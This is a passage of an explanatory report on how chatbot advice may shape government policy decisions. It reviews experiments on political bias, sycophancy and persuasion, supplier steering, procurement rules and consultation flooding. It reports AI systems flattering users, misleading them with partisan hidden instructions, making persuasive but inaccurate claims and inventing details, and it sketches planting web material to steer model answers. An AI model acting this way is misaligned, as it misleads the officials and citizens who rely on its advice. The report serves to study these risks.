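Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, tested how well models reconstruct the reasons for Romanian laws. They gave six models a description of the legal change in each of 15 legislative proposals, but withheld the official explanatory memorandum, which sets out why the law is needed. The models had to write the most likely justification in Romanian. Each model tried each proposal five times, which gave 450 texts. Another LLM then scored how closely each text matched the official memorandum, from 1 to 5.

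| Model | Closeness | Coverage of the arguments | Factual alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 | 4.45 | 4.09 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 | 4.37 | 4.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 | 4.64 | 4.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | 4.03 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.75 |

The models did best on laws that follow a familiar template. Laws that implement European Union directives or amend procedures averaged 4.53, while a proposal to earmark money for one religious institution averaged 3.93. The reasons for template laws are much the same in every member state, but the reasons for the earmark lie in Romanian politics, and the models instead gave generic justifications that read well.

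Haiku's scores show a related problem, which Lucau and Voicu call a competence trap. Its texts covered the right types of argument but were less reliable on details, with invented article numbers and wrong dates. An adviser can catch a wrong article number by looking it up, but catching a wrong motive takes someone who knows the history of the bill.

Lucau and Voicu conclude that the main risk for legislators is the models' ignorance of context rather than a stable ideological bias. The first part of this claim has some support, but the second goes beyond the data because they did not measure the ideological lean of the texts. They attribute the ignorance to thin training data, but they did not test this explanation by measuring how much Romanian material the models had trained on or by running the same test on a better-covered country. The prompt also demanded a justification, which left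 little room for a model to answer "I don't know".

The scores also call for some caution. The judging model never gave a score below 3, and it tended to score longer texts higher, which the three best models produced. Official memoranda are public justifications, so a high score shows that a model can imitate how a government explains a law, which may not be why the government wanted it.

The result still matters for the rent decision. Suppose the minister's coalition partner agreed to the rent cap only if it left out one city. If a new official later asks a chatbot why that city is exempt, the chatbot may explain the exemption by citing the city's vacancy rate. The figure may even be correct. But once this explanation goes into a brief, the vacancy rate becomes the official reason, and the brief leaves out the political bargain.

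### Political lean on particular issues

Many studies have given political questionnaires to LLMs, and most found the models moderate or slightly left of centre. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this average is misleading in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent* (2025). They asked 31 models to vote on 495 bills as members of the United States House of Representatives, and placed them on the same scale as the 551 legislators who had voted in the House. The method places voters who often vote the same way close together, without anybody having to decide beforehand which votes are left-wing.

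On the main dimension, which separates Democrats from Republicans, the models scored in the middle. On a second dimension, which the researchers associate with civil rights and social justice, the median model was more liberal than 86 per cent of the Democrats in Congress. The models also answered 46 survey questions on topics such as abortion, guns and immigration. A single model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one topic and to the right of committed Republicans on another. These opposing positions partly cancel out in an overall score.

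A minister takes advice on one issue at a time, so a neutral overall score for a vendor's chatbot gives her little protection against slanted advice. A chatbot that leans towards tenants on rents and towards employers on wages would look balanced in a questionnaire covering both issues, but it would still tilt her brief on a rent cap towards tenants.

It is uncertain how well these votes predict the advice a model would give. The models had to act as legislators and vote yea, nay or abstain, while a real brief gives several paragraphs of argument with caveats. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and some were very small. Lucau and Voicu also cite research in which a model's political orientation shifted with the language of the question, so results from American bills may not carry over to a ministry that works in German or Romanian. A developer can also change a model's lean on purpose.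 Elbouanani and colleagues largely erased or reversed their models' preference for left-leaning users by training them further on different political texts.

### When several users get the same slant

Ministries usually protect themselves against a slanted adviser by asking more than one. This works only if the advisers' errors are at least partly independent. Suppose three officials each draw up a list of options for the rent decision, and each has a 30 per cent chance of leaving out the housing allowance. If they work independently, the chance that all three leave it out is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. If they all copy the same chatbot answer, and that answer has a 30 per cent chance of leaving it out, the chance is still 30 per cent. When all three lists omit the allowance, the minister cannot tell from the lists alone whether the officials worked independently.

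AlgorithmWatch warns of this kind of convergence, in which several users receive similar framings and recommendations and mistake them for independent agreement. It is most likely if the officials word their prompts similarly, which a shared template or an instruction to write for the same minister would encourage.

The similarity of the answers people get depends first on whether they use the same model. Aldahoul and colleagues asked each model the same questions repeatedly and measured the consistency of its answers with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The median kappa was above 0.95. They had set the randomness of word selection as low as possible, so an ordinary chatbot will vary more, but a model's position on a bill was clearly not random. When a whole department moves to a single product, as the British Cabinet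 Office did with Gemini, its staff lose one source of variety in the answers they get.

Different models disagree considerably more. Aldahoul and colleagues found wide variation in overall ideology among their 31 models, and in one of their tests even models from the same family fell on different sides. Officials who use three unrelated chatbots are therefore likely to get differing opinions. This variation is the best evidence against a strong version of the convergence claim.

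But models with different politics can still miss the same things. In the Romanian study, largely the same proposals were hard for the best and the weakest models, and the three best models, from two competing companies, had almost identical closeness scores. A second chatbot asked about the earmarked church money would probably have given another generic justification. Elbouanani and colleagues also measured a left-leaning preference in models from two developers. They cite other work in which merely revealing a user's belief reduced the range of perspectives in a model's answers. That would narrow the advice in any office whose staff all describe the same minister to a chatbot.

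None of these studies compared briefs that officials in a real ministry wrote with AI, so the size of the effect in government is unknown. The results suggest that agreement may grow within parties but shrink between them. Ten CDU staff who each mention Merz's worries to an AI could all read that the evidence favours caution, while ten SPD staff could read the opposite. Both groups would arrive at the hearing believing they had checked the evidence.

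## Does AI advice change what people decide?

Slanted advice affects a decision only if it influences the person who receives it. Researchers have tested whether it does by randomly giving people different AI advice, or none, and comparing their choices. Nearly all the participants were members of the public, so the results may not apply to ministers.

### A partisan chatbot

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. Each participant chatted with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model. The researchers created the slant with hidden instructions and did not tell participants about it until the end.

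In the opinion task, participants rated two obscure policies on a seven-point scale, asked the model about them, and rated them again. One was a policy conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder. The other was a policy liberals usually support, such as the Lacey Act, an American wildlife law from 1900.

On the conservative policies, Democrats moved in the direction their model leaned. Their odds of a more conservative shift were about 2.7 times as high with the conservative model as with the neutral one (a coefficient of 0.98, which is the natural logarithm of that ratio). Compared with the neutral model, the liberal model turned Republicans against these policies (a coefficient of −0.79), but the conservative model had no clear effect on them, probably because they already agreed with its position.

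The conservative model reduced support for the liberal policies by similar amounts in both parties (1.44 among Democrats and 1.42 among Republicans). The liberal model had no more effect on that support than the neutral one, because the neutral one also moved both parties in a liberal direction.

In the budget task, which was closer to governing, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money between four areas. They gave the model a draft allocation, got feedback, discussed it and then made a final allocation. People whose model leaned against their own party changed their allocations the most.

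| Average change from first draft, in percentage points | Democrats with conservative model | Republicans with liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

In both groups, people moved a little over 8 per cent of the budget between the areas liberals tend to favour and those conservatives tend to favour. But people with the neutral model also revised their drafts. Compared with those revisions, the only statistically significant changes were in education and veterans' services among Democrats, and in education and public safety among Republicans.

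The three versions used mostly the same persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values and to authority, but emphasized different considerations. For example, the conservative model's responses focused more on security.

Recognising the bias did not seem to help. About 54 per cent of people given a partisan model noticed its bias, and they were swayed about as much as those who did not. People who said they knew more than average about AI may have been somewhat less affected. The clearest evidence is from Democrats rating conservative policies. In the budget task, the differences were borderline and appeared in only two comparisons. The researchers could not randomly assign knowledge of AI, so some other trait of these participants may explain the result. Fisher and colleagues recommend AI education on this basis, but the evidence for it is weak.

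### Flattery that did not polarise

An ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to be a Democrat or a Republican, so any slant is more likely to come from sycophancy. The usual worry is that sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already lean.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether AI advice changes people's decisions in a study of about 1,500 American adults. Each person completed ten of 30 decision tasks. Most of the tasks came from economics, such as investing money, estimating a tax bill or sharing a sum with a stranger. One measured people's support for a hypothetical policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10 per cent inflation.

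In each task, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided without a chat or first talked for about three minutes to a chatbot. This was either a chatbot instructed to behave like ChatGPT or a more sycophantic version that also tried to make them feel confident in their leaning. Each participant did some tasks under each of the three conditions, in random order.

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62 per cent supported the user's leaning, and it tended to agree with users and flatter them in all 30 tasks. The researchers then looked at the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. They measured it in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's choices normally vary. If "up" and "down" are the two leanings in a task, then

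change in gap = effect on people leaning up − effect on people leaning down = −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216.

| Condition | Considerations supporting the user's leaning | Gap between the two sides |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | n/a | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The gap between the two sides narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of its original size, as each side moved about 0.1 towards the other. Most of this narrowing disappeared with the more sycophantic chatbot, but people did not end up further apart than with no chat.

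A chatbot can favour the user's side and still weaken her confidence in it, because she has probably already thought of the arguments on her own side. Suppose the housing adviser leans towards a hard rent cap and has three arguments for it in mind. The chatbot gives her five arguments for the cap, including her three, and three against it that are new to her. She has learned two arguments for the cap and three against it, so most of what she learned from a sycophantic answer counts against her view.

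Conlon and Schwardmann favour an explanation of this kind, and some of their other results support it. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. People also became more certain of their choices, whether or not the task had a correct answer. More flattery widened the gap, whereas it should have narrowed it further if flattery had simply annoyed people into changing their minds.

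Few experts predicted this result. The researchers described the experiment to 249 specialists in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3 per cent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap. Only six predicted both that the ordinary chatbot would narrow it and that sycophancy would work against the narrowing. For this comparison the researchers used a slightly different measure, which handles yes-or-no tasks better and showed a smaller narrowing, of 0.13.

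These results are reassuring about ordinary chatbots, and first replies from 54 other models were on average about as sycophantic as the ordinary version tested. The results are less reassuring about answers written to please a particular politician's office, as in AlgorithmWatch's test, because those may be closer to the more sycophantic version, whose advice had no clear moderating effect.

The effect of AI advice may also depend on whether users expect flattery. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a theoretical paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, models an AI that balances accuracy against pleasing users. In the model, users who underestimate the flattery mistake it for information. Those who understand the AI's behavior can discount the predictable flattery, but they still learn less because the advice tracks the facts less closely.

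The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Democrats with the conservative model and Republicans with the liberal one also moved away from their initial positions. In both experiments, people may have been responding mainly to considerations they had overlooked, although neither team tested that explanation across both settings. If that explanation is right, which considerations an answer includes matters more than how flattering it sounds.

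### Everyday summaries

The gap between two sides also doesn't capture influence that shifts both sides equally. If a chatbot moves everyone by the same amount in the same direction, the gap stays the same. Two ministers who disagreed about rent caps could end up closer together and both further to the left, but the gap would show only that they had moved closer.

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, looked for a shift of this kind. They had 1,912 Americans read summaries of the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to university departments of ethnic studies. One group read Wikipedia's text, another read summaries that GPT-4o wrote without being told to take a side, and two more read versions with a deliberate liberal or conservative framing. All the summaries were accurate.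 Participants then answered questions about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

Readers of the ordinary AI summaries were slightly more liberal than readers of Wikipedia, averaging 3.57 against 3.47, a small difference of 0.14 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, a random reader of the AI summary would be more liberal than a random reader of Wikipedia about 54 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. The liberal framing had about twice the effect, and the conservative framing moved opinions about as far in the other direction.

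The result for the ordinary summaries calls for some caution because Shu and colleagues found no significant effect of those summaries when they looked separately at liberals, moderates and conservatives. Wikipedia is also not a neutral baseline, so the experiment shows that the two sources lead to different opinions but not which is more balanced. Still, the result is consistent with Fisher and colleagues' finding that their neutral model moved people in a liberal direction on some topics. Daniel Karell, the senior author on Shu's paper, calls the effects modest but thinks they could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*.

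### What a model can do when told to persuade

The ordinary chatbots above had no instructions to win an argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what happens when a model does. The team, mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, had members of the public discuss British policy proposals by text with an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions.

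On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI systems raised agreement by about 13.9 points more than a chat about a non-political subject did, compared with 8.3 for the debaters and 6.9 for the canvassers. The AI's lead over the debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to short messages at human speed, though those debaters had by then practised against it. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were wrong.

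Among people whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is less reassuring for political decisions than for public opinion, because a minister may sign an order the day after reading the advice, and the order stays in force even if she later returns to her original view.

These figures show how far advice could move people if someone gave the model a side to argue for, so they should not be read as estimates of what happens when an adviser asks a chatbot for a neutral brief.

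### Do the results apply to ministers and officials?

Few experiments have tested how AI advice changes the decisions of politicians or officials. Most of the work inside government measures speed or quality. According to PublicTechnology's *Government reveals AI vs human tests for policy reports* (2025), a British evidence review took 90.5 hours with AI and 117.75 hours without it. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes an experiment at Ireland's central bank in which evaluators scored answers about documents 17 per cent higher when people used AI. A randomised trial with 1,559 Pakistani judges, described in The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, was about courts' productivity. These measures would not show whether AI changed the policy a review recommended.

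Other studies do involve policymakers but examine whether they trust or use AI evidence. *Evaluating the efficacy and role of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policy making* (Breisinger, 2023) is a registered plan to compare how policymakers in poorer countries rate policy notes by researchers and by AI, and to test whether disclosing the use of AI changes the ratings. *GenAI* examines Italian policymakers' preferences about using AI to summarise research. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* is a registered trial that gives government officials in Sri Lanka an AI tool for searching policy documents and evaluations. Trust and use don't show whether AI advice changes decisions, because a minister could trust an AI summary without changing her mind, or distrust it and still absorb its framing.

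That leaves the public experiments, whose settings differ from ministries in several ways. Expertise probably gives some protection. If people change their minds because a chatbot raises points they had overlooked, experts should change theirs less, because they have overlooked fewer. Conlon and Schwardmann's results weakly support this. The gap narrowed by 0.36 standard deviations when participants had got a comprehension question wrong and by 0.19 otherwise, but this difference could be due to chance. In the persuasion experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. But ministers are often not experts in their own portfolios, and even the housing adviser may know little about how a rent cap affects disabled tenants.

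Having staff also means that one person chats with the AI and another decides. The adviser is like the participants who discussed their budgets with a model, while the minister, who reads a two-page brief, is more like the people who read a finished summary. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*, people who wrote with a slanted AI assistant moved towards its position, and moved more than people who saw similar suggestions as static text. The adviser’s views may therefore shift more than the minister’s, but the minister relies on the brief that the adviser writes.

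Other people's advice can weaken the chatbot's influence. In *Formal Evidence*, an experiment at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, policymakers gave significant weight to local experts' advice and also valued evaluations from their own country. A general chatbot may offer little of either. Local experts' advice protects a minister only if she hears it and the experts have not consulted the same chatbot.

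Party lines leave less room for AI advice to change decisions on well-known issues. Fisher and colleagues deliberately chose obscure topics, and they suggest that partisans are less predictable when party leaders haven't given them a cue. The coalition agreement may settle whether to cap rents, but probably not whether the exemption should cover homes first let after 1 January 2027. The experimental evidence is most relevant to details like this, which can determine who benefits from the law.

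The effect of deadlines is harder to guess. A rushed adviser has less time to consult a second source, but she may also skim the chatbot's answer and take in less of it. None of these experiments compared people on a deadline with people who had plenty of time.

Nobody can therefore reliably estimate the effect in a ministry. Even a small shift could change some close decisions. Suppose a government faces 100 yes-or-no decisions, and its initial leanings follow a bell curve centred on indifference. If AI advice pushed every leaning in the same direction by 0.14 standard deviations, the size of the shift from the ordinary history summaries, about six decisions would flip. It would be hard to tell afterwards which ones had changed.

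Researchers could test whether AI advice changes politicians' decisions. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases* describes an online experiment, without AI, with 232 elected local policymakers in the United States, including mayors and council members. A similar group could state which way they lean on a proposal, read a brief that officials had written with or without AI, and then decide.

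Even that experiment would miss part of the effect. In the budget task, for example, participants could only move money between four areas the researchers had chosen. If a chatbot had left the housing allowance off the minister's list, an experiment that measures only how she chooses among the remaining options would find no effect.

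## Can someone steer the advice on purpose?

Most of the slants described so far were unintended, but three groups could also slant the advice deliberately. The companies that supply the models could do it, sometimes because a government requires it as a condition of purchase. Outsiders could publish material for models to find or learn from, and campaigners could flood a ministry with AI-written letters. There is much stronger evidence that these methods are possible than that anyone has used one to change a particular political decision.

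### What suppliers can build in

A supplier can influence a model's answers during training by choosing which answers to reward. It can also add instructions, usually hidden from users, to every conversation. Fisher and colleagues used such instructions to make their partisan chatbots.

Developers of the most capable models also write documents, sometimes called constitutions, that set out how a model should behave. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, argues that these documents affect which policy advice a model offers, which framings it treats as legitimate and which requests it refuses. A government that buys the model also gets those defaults. A ministry may never find out that its chatbot tends to use one framing of the housing problem, whereas a country that a foreign power cuts off from SWIFT, the messaging network that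 banks use for payments, knows that someone is coercing it.

Customers can often change the defaults with their own instructions or further training, so the risk is greatest for governments that lack the skills or the mandate to do so. This is mainly an argument about how influence could work. The most direct evidence that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite is Buyl and colleagues' finding that models reflect their creators' ideological commitments.

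The best-documented case of slanted output from a government supplier is Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) describes a warning about Grok that a coalition of civil society groups, including Hickok's own, sent to the White House budget office. The coalition's examples included claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and scepticism about the Holocaust death toll. Federal agencies kept using Grok, including on a Pentagon platform that more than 3 million people can access. The examples don't establish that anyone at xAI intended the slant, and they are not policy advice to officials.

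A model may also mislead users without anyone at the company intending it. According to Hickok, xAI acknowledged deception, sycophancy and political bias in its documentation for Grok 4, but gave no meaningful detail on what it was doing about them. The later document for Grok 4.1 does not mention bias. Because such documents describe a model's general behaviour, they are a reason to test the model before using it for policy work, but they are not evidence that it has misled a minister.

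### Why a few suppliers matter

In March 2026 the American government's shared AI site listed six suppliers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft. xAI had a separate deal at $0.42 per agency for 18 months, and OpenAI had one at $1. At those prices an agency has little financial reason to look for other suppliers.

Suppose that 20 ministries use chatbots, and that each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of building in a slant towards landlords. On average, two ministries will get slanted advice, however many suppliers there are. But the chance of a slant across much of the government depends heavily on the number of suppliers. If each ministry has its own, and the suppliers make their choices independently, the chance that at least ten ministries get slanted advice is

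P(X ≥ 10) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 10 to 20,

which is about seven in a million. If all 20 share one supplier, the chance is 10 per cent, and every ministry is then affected. Real suppliers fall somewhere in between, because they train their models in similar ways.

A shared supplier also makes a slant harder to notice. When a newspaper prints a slanted story, its rivals can attack it in public, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that conversations with AI are private, so nobody else sees the framing. Sharing a supplier also makes deliberate steering easier, because someone who wants to influence 20 ministries only has to pressure one company.

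A supplier gains some power even if it has no political aims. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that outages, sudden changes to a model and the supplier's leverage could alter decisions once AI is central to making them. A government can depend less on a supplier by running an open-weight model itself, as Switzerland reportedly does with GovGPT. The government then controls when the model changes, but someone in government has to decide whose values the adapted model should follow.

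### When the customer sets the politics

Governments can also put pressure on suppliers. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The budget office's memorandum on carrying it out, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025), requires agencies to write two principles into new LLM contracts. "Truth-seeking" means that a model's outputs must be accurate and indicate uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into the outputs, unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

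The case for such a rule is reasonable. A ministry shouldn't have to pay for a chatbot that secretly argues for one party, and no supplier has a democratic mandate to slant its advice. But the rule covers only a small part of the problem, because it prohibits intentional slant and most of the slant researchers have measured appears to be unintended. The exception for judgments the user prompted is also wide. In AlgorithmWatch's test, for example, the supplier could argue that the worries in the email from Merz's office had prompted the answer.

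Enforcement depends heavily on the vendors. OMB's memorandum tells agencies to request a usage policy, documentation about the model, user guides and a way to send feedback. Agencies that think they need more may also request items from a second list, which includes the standing instructions. Hickok objects that vendors evaluate their own models, that complaints mostly go to the vendor, and that agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". The memorandum is somewhat stronger on complaints than her account suggests, since it also requires agencies to set up a process for their own staff to report violations.

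The larger difficulty is that the buyer decides what counts as ideology. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the executive order gives one example of an "ideological dogma", DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion programmes). A supplier that wants to keep its contracts can easily work out which kind of answer is more likely to cause trouble.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, has moved away from this language. Its March 2026 draft would have barred models from refusing requests because of a vendor's policies, according to Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause*. The version that took effect on 19 October drops the ban on partisan judgments and asks for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government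 may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time.

In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but says she doesn't know what that phrase means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still use the clause to coerce a vendor, though less easily than under the drafts. The Pentagon has kept the original principles. Its October 2026 guidance gives contractors 15 business days to answer a notice about an output that may violate those principles, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

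OMB's second list includes a better standard, testing a model with pairs of prompts on political topics. If a model writes a confident case for a rent cap and a hesitant one against it, anyone can see the difference, whichever side they support. An outsider has no comparable way to measure "unsolicited ideological content."

A government can credibly threaten to stop using a company's AI. In early 2026 the Trump administration told agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude, and GSA ended the company's government-wide agreement, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026). The dispute was over limits on how the Pentagon could use the model, so it is evidence of the government's power as a customer, not of political steering.

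The pressure may also reach other users. In FedScoop's *Vetting of ‘ideological bias’ in AI models in new Trump plan*, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics said that federal purchasing can put "significant downstream pressure" on product design, especially at smaller firms. If a company sells the same model everywhere, an American contract could affect the advice a Swedish minister gets. The rules are public, but they don't show whether they have changed any model's policy advice.

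### Material planted for models to find

An outsider who cannot influence the supplier can still publish text online. A model may learn from it in training, or find it later through a web search. The search route is quicker, because the text a chatbot retrieves goes straight into the prompt.

Miyazaki and Hall's *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (2026) provides indirect evidence that someone could steer the advice on purpose. During Japan's 2026 lower house election, they gave 36,300 invented voter profiles to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, all with web search, and asked which party to support. The models recommended the Japanese Communist Party 37 to 98 percentage points more often for profiles that opposed amending the constitution than for profiles with no stated views, even though two other parties held equally left-leaning positions on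 that issue.

Miyazaki and Hall trace the pattern to which sources the models could access. The Communist Party's website and newspaper are fully open, while major Japanese news organisations block the programs that collect text for AI. The models also often mistook the party's newspaper for independent journalism. For GPT-5 Mini, party websites were the main type of source in 42.2 per cent of responses and national newspapers in 12.9 per cent.

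This explanation is probably incomplete. When limited to ordinary web search, Grok cited mostly national newspapers in 48 per cent of its responses, yet the Grok models showed the largest shifts towards the Communist Party on the constitutional question. The researchers could also count only the links a model displayed, which may differ from what it read.

The party had not planted anything, and the advice was for voters. But someone who wanted to influence a ministry could create the same conditions. In the rent case, a landlords' association could set up a free, well-organised "housing research centre" online while the academic journals stay behind paywalls. Each page could be accurate, and the adviser's chatbot might still cite the centre more than any other source. A tool without web search, such as Redbox, would not find the centre's pages, but it can still summarise a slanted report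 that an official has uploaded.

### Flooded consultations

Campaigners can also change what officials feed into the model, rather than the model itself. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether politicians would treat AI-written letters as real ones. They sent 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators on six issues, including guns, taxes and policing. Undergraduates wrote half of them and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote the rest. According to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* (2023), the response rates differed by less than 2 per cent. On education, legislators answered the AI-written emails slightly more often.

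In the article, a former congressman concludes that legislators found the AI's letters as credible as human ones. That goes a little too far, because an office may reply politely to a letter it doubts or ignores. Still, he recalls that his briefing memos before a vote included a tally of constituents' emails and calls, and a letter can add to such a tally even if no one finds it persuasive.

Suppose 2,400 of the 4,000 responses to the rent consultation, or 60 per cent, support a cap. If one campaign adds 2,000 AI-written objections, support falls to 2,400 out of 6,000, or 40 per cent. Even if the chatbot sorts every response correctly, the minister could get the wrong impression of how much support the cap has.

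Some legislators in the experiment became suspicious and ignored emails that did not identify the writer as a local constituent, or whose style did not fit the district. One legislator from a less affluent area said that his constituents "write like they talk", so he dismissed formal letters as spam or mail from outside the district. Today this rule would also exclude a real constituent who had asked a chatbot to improve her letter.

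Since then the tools have become easier to use. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School, told Stokel-Walker that people in Britain can already use an AI tool to object to planning applications. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that software for detecting AI-written text becomes less reliable when the text is lightly edited. Even without AI, American activists sent so many requests for public records after the 2020 election that Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert staff from running elections. A foreign state could plausibly swamp a consultation with AI-written responses, but Stokel-Walker presents this as a risk and gives no confirmed case.

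Schmitz suggests that governments "just get every citizen to say one thing". This would stop one person from posing as 2,000, but it requires verifying identity, which could deter a tenant who is afraid of her landlord from speaking up. It also would not stop a campaign from persuading 2,000 real people to submit letters that a chatbot wrote for each of them.

People can have good reasons to comment more than once. A tenant may respond to the first proposal and then discover that the revised version exempts her building. She may also want to correct a mistake, or write both for herself and for the residents' group she chairs. A strict limit on comments would stop her from contributing when she has the most useful information.

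The limit makes more sense for counting than for reading. The ministry could count each person once per stage of the consultation, let people replace or add to what they said, and read every new argument regardless of how many people made it. This would protect the twelve disabled tenants, whose letters matter because of what they describe but would be a tiny share of any count. Someone would still have to find the new arguments among a large number of submissions, and if AI does that work, its errors affect who gets heard.

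Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that complicated forms or paid priority channels would favour people with more resources. They prefer platforms where participants vote on short statements, or panels of randomly selected citizens. Both make flooding harder, but a panel includes fewer people, and a vote on prepared statements may not let participants raise a problem that nobody in the ministry had thought of.

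### What a ministry could detect itself

Floods and planted web pages leave traces a ministry can examine. Staff can look for sudden bursts of similar responses and contact a random sample of the senders. They can open the pages a chatbot cites, find out who pays for them, and ask the same question with web search turned off. These checks work less well for material a model learned in training, because the answer may not link to the page that influenced it.

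A supplier's choices are harder for a ministry to see. Asking a model the same policy questions every month may reveal that it has changed, and comparing two suppliers' models may reveal that they differ. Neither comparison shows why, and neither would detect a slant that both models shared from the start. To find the cause, someone independent of the supplier needs access to the standing instructions, the training guidelines and the record of changes. GSA's clause is a partial step, since it requires contractors to report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias.

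Even an independent audit of the supplier may miss pressure from the government. If a minister's colleagues have told the company which answers count as ideological, her staff may not want to look for the effect on the advice, and the company may think it is complying with the contract. Parliament and the public would need to see the contract terms to know there was anything to look for.

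## Why does it matter for democracy if the decision is a good one?

Suppose nobody has steered the chatbot's advice and the minister's rent cap works. Rents stabilise, developers keep building, and most tenants are better off. It may seem fussy to object that the chatbot supplied the framing and half the reasons.

The force of the objection depends partly on what makes a decision legitimate, meaning that people have good reason to accept it even if they disagree with it. On an instrumental view, democracy is valuable because it tends to produce good results, so anything that improves the results is welcome. On a procedural view, the way people reach a decision matters in itself, so even an excellent rent law would be less legitimate if a dictator imposed it. In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, the political scientist Henrik Skaug Sætra (2020) argues that we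 should not start by assuming the procedural view, because anything that challenges democracy would then be bad by definition.

Even someone who cares only about results has to care about the process to some extent. It may take years to find out how a rent cap affects construction, and landlords and tenants will disagree about what counts as success. Until the effects are known, citizens can judge the decision only by who made it and why.

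### Who answers for the decision?

The accountability argument starts from the idea that voters can fairly punish or reward a politician only for choices she made. They also need her to explain those choices so they can tell bad judgement from bad luck. If a chatbot framed the decision and she never noticed, part of the choice was not hers and she cannot explain that part. Voting her out would then be a poor way to correct a mistake.

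In the review *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle, Sætra and colleagues worry that AI could blur responsibility when a policy fails. They mention an airline that tried to avoid blame for a chatbot's wrong advice to a customer by treating the chatbot as a legal entity responsible for its own decisions.

A minister who follows an AI's advice can still be blamed for the orders she signs. Ministers have always relied on advisers, and blaming a chatbot is no better an excuse than blaming a private secretary. Sætra concedes that this argument would fail if AI made policy on its own, because politicians would no longer control the system as they control their officials. He suggests holding the AI's makers legally responsible or setting up a council to supervise it. Neither fully replaces an election, since voters can't vote out a software company.

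The reply is weaker on explanation. Political scientists often describe government as a chain of principals and agents. A principal gives a task to an agent whose work she can't fully observe, and controls him through monitoring and the threat of sanctions. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) applies this theory to AI, which has no intentions but can still produce something other than what the principal wanted. If a human adviser leaves the housing allowance out of a brief, the minister can ask him why, and he has a reputation to lose. A chatbot asked the same question writes a new text, which may not describe what produced the brief.

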